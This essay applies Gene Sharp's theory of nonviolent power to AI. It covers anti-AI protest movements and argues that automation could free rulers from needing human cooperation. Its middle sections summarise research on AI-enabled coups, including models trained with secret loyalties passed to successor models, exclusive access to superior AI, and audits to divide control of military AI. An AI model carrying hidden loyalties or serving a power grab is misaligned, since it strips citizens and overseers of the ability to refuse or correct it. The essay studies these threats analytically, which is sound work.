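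On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to create international tools for slowing development if AI begins to advance beyond human control. The companies would struggle to replace these employees, at least until AI does much more of their work. But signing a petition does not involve withholding work, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape this one. The signatories would have far more influence if their employers believed they might stop working.

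Opponents of data centres have denied companies material resources. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, campaigners lost a council vote on a Meta data centre in December 2021. But Meta needed state-owned land, and Waging Nonviolence's *the data center fight is going global* (2026) reports that the Senate blocked the sale while local elections gave the council to a party that opposed the project. Meta gave up by July 2022. Refusing to sell property is number 82 on Sharp's list. In the United States, NationofChange's *10 reasons to resist AI* (2026) puts the value of data-centre projects stopped or delayed in 2025 at $156 billion. Some of those projects were only delayed, and companies can often build in a neighbouring county instead.

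Da Rui and Fournes keep PauseAI away from such groups because parts of the industry portray them as saboteurs or foreign plants. The caution is understandable for an organisation that wants to look mainstream, but it also separates PauseAI from the people who have so far caused the companies the most trouble.

### Can votes do the work of strikes?

PauseAI's answer to the objection that its marchers supply nothing AI companies need is that the companies need politicians' permission, and politicians need votes. A retired teacher can't withhold anything from Google DeepMind, but she can withhold her vote from a politician who could regulate it. The argument is sound, but withholding votes is ordinary politics in a democracy, and Tilly explains it better than Sharp does. This fits Martin's observation that Sharp's theory is least useful in liberal democracies.

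The threat is hard to make credible. Stop AI cites a 2023 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence, but few people vote on that issue. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, an Australian PauseAI volunteer recalled a politician's aide claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI, at a time when surveys found that four-fifths of people were worried about it. A PauseAI tool now lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute. This increases the number of messages, but makes each one weaker evidence that the sender will remember the issue on polling day.

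PauseAI is strongest in Europe and has no organised presence in Asia, while the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. European voters can press their governments to propose a treaty, but they can't vote against an American president who refuses to sign it. So far PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 60 British politicians have signed an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. That is good access for a group with so little money, but PauseAI is still far from winning a binding limit on AI development.

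In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred look to trade unions for the political pressure that campaigns for a ban lack. They expect rapid job losses to turn labour movements in many countries against AI, and they argue that this anger could win a lasting international ban. One objection is that dangerous models might arrive before the backlash. They reply that developers need investors, who want products that sell, so automation should spread before dangerous models arrive.

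Sterri and Skjelbred accept that if workers mobilise only after AI has harmed them, their strategy might require safety advocates to oppose measures that soften the harm, at least in the short run. They call this ethically dubious and admit that it could fail if it became public, which seems likely now that they have published it in a journal. Timing is also a problem because workers can strike most effectively while employers still need them. Once AI has replaced them, they can apply pressure only through their votes and their anger.

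### Keeping protest nonviolent

PauseAI and Stop AI both promise nonviolence. PauseAI also requires its members to obey the law and promises to publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence. Stop AI says it will never turn violent and will condemn anyone who does.

Stop AI had to act on that promise in November 2025. Its new leader, Matthew Hall, had been moving its message beyond extinction to other harms. Morgan reports that a co-founder who disliked the change hit Hall several times after being refused access to the group's money. According to Hall, the co-founder also said that nonviolence was over for him. Stop AI expelled the co-founder. When he disappeared, a member warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* described a threat that an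 activist had "purportedly" made, and members of Stop AI said they knew of no specific threat. Both groups condemned violence.

That response is hard to fault, since the group gave up a founder, alerted the authorities and told the public what had happened. At a vigil soon after, members prayed for the lives of people who work at AI companies. But the episode exposed a problem with the group's reasoning. Stop AI argues in its proposal that a criminal record won't matter if everyone is dead, and someone desperate enough could say the same of an assault charge. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to the group, publicly asked activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home.

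Violence would also end any chance, already small, that these groups have of benefiting from what Sharp called political jiu-jitsu. It depends on an opponent overreacting in public, and AI companies have mostly ignored their protesters or left them to the police.

Lawful disruption and illegal blockades may both reduce support for a movement. A PauseAI volunteer's essay, *Explaining the Joke*, sets out the case for disruptive protest, which PauseAI avoids so that cautious people feel able to join. A reader replied by citing an experiment in which average support for a movement fell from 3.07 when its protest was moderate to about 2.6 when it was extreme. The volunteer answered that people can dislike a movement and still support its cause, and that disruption may recruit committed activists even if it puts others off. The experiment measured onlookers' immediate reactions, so it can't show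 whether blockades help or harm over several years.

### Protesting too early

Some people who fear advanced AI think campaigners should wait, and *Explaining the Joke* lists their reasons. Calling for a pause now might use up political capital that campaigners will need later. Governments may do nothing until an AI system causes an undeniable disaster, in which case campaigning now is wasted effort. Warnings that come too soon may also make the whole field look alarmist.

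The essay replies that people will interpret a disaster through the ideas already in circulation, and that regulation gets harder as the economy comes to depend on AI, as happened with fossil fuels. Da Rui and Fournes also argue that only an existing organisation can use what the Englers call the "moment of the whirlwind", when an event suddenly brings huge numbers of people into a movement.

Something like that moment came in September 2026. After reports that AI agents had hacked companies, and warnings of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, according to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. Three years of small protests, the first of which drew two people, had evidently not put the public off, and newcomers had a group to join. Two months later about 1,000 people marched in London,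 more than three times the February turnout but a small fraction of those who had signed up.

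## The argument that AI could free rulers from needing cooperation

In 1984 Koen Koch objected that modern states have gathered so many sources of power into their own machinery that a ruler could lose popular support and hardly notice. Brian Martin replied that officials, police and soldiers run that machinery, so the ruler needs their consent too.

Martin's reply works only while people run that machinery. If AI systems did the work of clerks, police officers and soldiers, there would be nobody inside the state to withdraw consent, and Koch's objection would stand. In Sharp's terms, the argument runs:

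1. A ruler cannot govern alone. He needs others to work, pay, administer and punish for him.
2. Until now those others have been people, who can refuse.
3. The risk of refusal limits what a ruler does, even when nobody is refusing.
4. AI systems could come to do most of this work, and would obey whoever controls them more reliably than people do.
5. Rulers will have strong reasons to use them.
6. A ruler who controlled such systems could therefore do without most people's cooperation, and would lose one of the main limits on his power.

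Premises 1 to 3 restate Sharp. Premise 4 is a forecast that combines a claim about ability with a claim about obedience, since a machine might be able to do a soldier's job and still refuse an order.

### Taxes, security forces and law

In the best-known version of this argument, *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base their chapter on states on Charles Tilly, the political scientist Margaret Levi and research on oil-rich countries, rather than on Sharp. (David Krueger, who founded Evitable, is a co-author.) They argue that governments and economies serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human work. Competition could end this dependence without anyone planning it, they argue, because companies and governments that replace people with cheaper and faster AI will outcompete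 those that don't.

They look at three things citizens contribute to the state, beginning with taxes. Tilly argued that states became more inclusive because they relied on their people for money and soldiers. Levi argued that even tax collection depends on most people paying voluntarily. A rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, needs less money from its citizens and can use that income to keep elites and the army loyal. If AI produced most of a country's output, its government might be in a similar position.

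*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, gives a formula for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP: (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)). α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how far the taxable labour base shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 1, a rise in capital's share from 40 to 80 per cent cuts the maximum from 37.5 to about 17 per cent of GDP. The government could make up the difference by taxing AI and pay everyone an income from the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would reduce poverty but not restore citizens' power, because they would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them.

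Security forces restrain a government in two ways. They might overthrow it, or stand aside while someone else does, if it treats them or the part of the population they come from too badly. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders, as the Belgrade police did in 2000. Automating the work of security forces would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance might also let a government stop a protest before it began.

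Law also depends on cooperation, because people use their own judgement to write, interpret and enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems will take over much of this work and make the law too complex for citizens to use without AI. Judges can also refuse a ruler's demands, and *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* ranked them as the most effective opponents of leaders who weaken democracy. A government that replaced judges with AI would remove this source of opposition.

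### Taking power with very few helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is about deliberate seizures of power. Coups are rare in established democracies partly because soldiers won't join them and expect other soldiers to refuse too. The paper describes three ways in which AI much more capable than the systems of 2025 could remove this obstacle.

- **AI loyal to one leader.** A head of state could insist that military robots obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first.
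- **Secret loyalties.** The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, including those the company sells to the armed forces.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could have far more capable AI than anyone else. They could use it to plan, to develop weapons or to hack the army's own systems, with no human staff to expose them.

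A plotter wouldn't need to automate a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. Forethought adds that AI workers could make strikes against the new regime ineffective. The new ruler could also replace his helpers with AI, whereas past dictators who purged their allies had to replace them with other people.

### Illustration: the chance that somebody refuses

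Suppose that a coup fails if any participant refuses orders, and that each participant independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. With *n* people, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 99.4 per cent for 100 people and 23 per cent for five. A plotter who could replace 95 of the 100 people with obedient machines would raise the chance that nobody refuses from 0.6 per cent to 77 per cent.

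The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation wrongly assumes that soldiers decide independently, when in fact they watch what other soldiers do. If all 100 followed the group, the chance of any refusal would be 5 per cent regardless of their number, but a refusal would involve everyone. Real armies fall somewhere between independence and full conformity, so at least one refusal is less likely than calculated and a mass refusal is much more likely. The plotter would also choose his five most loyal helpers, whose chance of refusing is probably well below 5 per cent.

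Copies of one AI model are much more likely than soldiers to all respond to an order in the same way. If a thousand copies receive the same order in the same circumstances, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the public has something like one chance of a refusal instead of a thousand.

### What would a ruler still need from people?

The table applies Sharp's six sources of power to a ruler with very capable AI. Sharp never did this, and neither did Kulveit and colleagues or Forethought.

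| Source | What people supply now | What AI might replace | What would stay human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Belief that the ruler has a right to command | Much of the work of persuading them | The belief itself, though he might need it less |
| Human resources | Soldiers, officials and workers | Most office work, then physical work as robots improve | The few who give the AI its orders |
| Skills and knowledge | Engineering, administration, military planning | Most expertise that people can write down or demonstrate | Local knowledge and personal contacts, for a time |
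| Intangible factors | Habits of obedience, faith in a cause | The need for morale among those who carry out orders | The attitudes of everyone else |
| Material resources | Labour, taxes and goods | Labour in mines, factories and transport | Ownership of land, chips and power stations, some of it abroad |
| Sanctions | Police, guards, informers and soldiers | Surveillance first, then armed force | Arrests and imprisonment, until robots can do them |

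Authority and the intangible factors differ from Sharp's other sources of power because they depend on subjects' beliefs, which machines can't supply. Rulers have wanted this belief largely because people who believe in them work, pay and fight for them. If machines did those things, public contempt would weaken a ruler much less.

People might keep their jobs and still lose this kind of power. In the essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti supposes that automation moves workers into jobs where customers want a human being, such as therapy, fitness coaching or craft brewing. He says nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike. In his account, a group has power if it can coordinate and can either fight or withhold essential work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too scattered to coordinate. People in an automated economy could be educated and in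 constant contact, but would have no way to "withdraw the consent of the governed". That phrase is the closest any of these writers comes to Sharp's language, although it echoes the American Declaration of Independence and Borretti doesn't mention Sharp.

Borretti also raises an objection to his own argument, which is that rich countries have moved most of their workers into services without becoming less democratic. He replies that the rest of the workforce can still stop everything, as strikes in France show, and that office workers benefit from the leverage of dockers and lorry drivers. He says he dislikes this reply because it is hard to test, since it implies that democracies could look healthy until machines replaced the last essential workers.

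### How far replacement has gone

Forethought expects AI companies to automate much of their own research, which would let executives replace the researchers. For now, the companies need those researchers, so petitions from their staff have some influence.

There are early, uneven signs that AI is replacing workers in the wider economy. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found signs of AI reducing employment among people at the start of their careers, but not among experienced workers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at around 60 per cent, and employees' pay and benefits alone come to roughly half of national income. The US government is therefore a long way from being able to do without taxing workers.

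States already use AI for repression, though people still carry it out. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six government and police systems, including Sfera, which lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay by facial recognition. By 2022, Sfera had helped the police detain 141 people for taking part in protests. The police also arrested former protesters in the days leading up to major holidays, before any protest had taken place. Officers still had to make those arrests and could have refused. But because Sfera identified the people to look for, the state needed fewer informers and less help from the public.

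Keeping a person involved may not preserve much of a check either. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza. The military said analysts verified each target, but according to the reports they spent about 20 seconds on each and checked only that the target was male. An analyst with a quota and 20 seconds per target could in theory refuse to approve one, but would have little time to find a reason to.

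### Would rulers depend on engineers and suppliers instead?

Someone has to build the AI, make its chips and keep both running. A ruler who no longer needed a million clerks and soldiers might still need a few thousand engineers and a handful of companies, and they could refuse him. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows what can happen when a supplier refuses to cooperate.

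Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded on 24 February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its timeline from a court opinion. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine reported to government contractors in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026). In March the Defense Department formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

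Anthropic sued in two courts. According to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, it largely won in San Francisco in August because the court found that the government had violated its right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate Pentagon decision by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the judges noted Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

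In Sharp's terms, Anthropic was a locus of power that withheld skills and material resources. It was able to do so partly because it could sue the government and win, as it did in San Francisco. A supplier in a dictatorship would not have that protection. But refusing did not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's conditions. The government began removing Anthropic as a supplier, and the appeals court agreed that a supplier's restrictions could make its product a security risk. Other AI companies now know they might be treated the same way if they refuse.

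Chipmakers are harder to replace, and the most important ones are outside the United States and China. But withholding chips works slowly, because a data centre can run for years on the chips it already has. A strike stops work the same day, so engineers could act faster, at least until AI does most of their work.

The objection is correct that a ruler would still depend on somebody, but this gives the public little reassurance, because a ruler can more easily pay, watch or threaten a few thousand specialists than a whole population. The specialists may also have little in common with the people he mistreats. Borretti expects that the few humans in command would eventually lose control to their own AI systems. The ruler would then depend on the AI, and that dependence wouldn't help his subjects either.

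### Could AI systems refuse unlawful orders?

If developers trained military and government AI to refuse to take part in a coup, the similarity between copies would become an advantage. A plotter can usually find some soldiers who will obey, but every copy of a well-trained model might refuse. This is a direct objection to premise 4, and the most hopeful of the objections because it doesn't require people to keep doing work that machines do better.

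Forethought recommends such training but describes several obstacles. Leaders have legitimate authority, so a system that obeyed none of their orders would be useless. In a constitutional crisis, courts and officials may disagree about what the law is, and a leader with AI advisers could construct a legal justification good enough to persuade the AI soldiers. Armies may also be unwilling to buy weapons that judge their orders. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" suggests another problem. An AI system that refused only illegal orders would carry out any surveillance the law allowed, and rulers can change the law.

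Soldiers can decide for themselves to refuse an order, but whether an AI system refuses depends on whoever trains it and can retrain it. Forethought therefore wants outside auditors to check AI systems for hidden loyalties, governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and rules to stop any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would divide power among the people who oversee the systems, recreating some of the division that large human workforces provide without anyone designing it.

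### Does AI help movements as much as rulers?

Protesters can use AI too. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026), the report of a Harvard workshop in December 2025, describes how AI could help organisers summarise what canvassers hear on doorsteps, translate material about past campaigns, and test their plans against an AI playing a hostile government. Belarusian activists have used a chatbot as a fake election candidate, and AI newsreaders reported on Venezuela's crackdown in 2024.

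The participants thought that authoritarian governments had adopted AI earlier, and that AI couldn't replace the personal relationships movements depend on. They also worried that new activists might never learn to organise if AI did all the routine work.

Even if AI helped movements more than governments, it would mainly help them coordinate. A perfectly organised general strike has little effect on a ruler who doesn't need the strikers' work. AI tools for movements are therefore most valuable now, while rulers still depend on people.

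### Oil states and mass armies

The comparison with oil states supports the argument less well than people who make it suggest. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend oil money on public services. Oil doesn't always prevent democracy either. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although Norwegians still work and pay high taxes.

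*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, reports disagreement over whether data and computing power resemble oil at all. Unlike an oilfield, which can't move, AI companies can shift their profits to countries with lower taxes, so a government that depended on AI revenue might have to keep them happy, much as other governments have to satisfy taxpayers.

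The historical link between armies and voting is also uncertain. Many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars, and one explanation is that rulers were compensating the citizens they needed as soldiers. On this view, robot armies would remove a reason for rulers to share power. But von Knebel warns that there are few cases and many other possible causes. The essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* raises the possibility that robot soldiers will follow orders people would balk at. A commenter on the essay pointed out that pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, centuries before most Europeans could vote.

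Doubts about this history weaken the claim that rulers will take rights away once they no longer need people, but have less bearing on whether people could stop the rulers. Institutions and habits might protect voters for a long time, and Borretti considers this kind of inertia the most likely reason his prediction would fail.

Another commenter on the same essay argued that no number of robots could protect mines and factories from a truly hostile population, so a ruler would still need people to accept him. The commenter allowed one exception, a ruler willing to kill or drive out everyone who lived there. Lipsitz and Kritzer made the same exception in 1975, when such a ruler would still have needed soldiers willing to do it.
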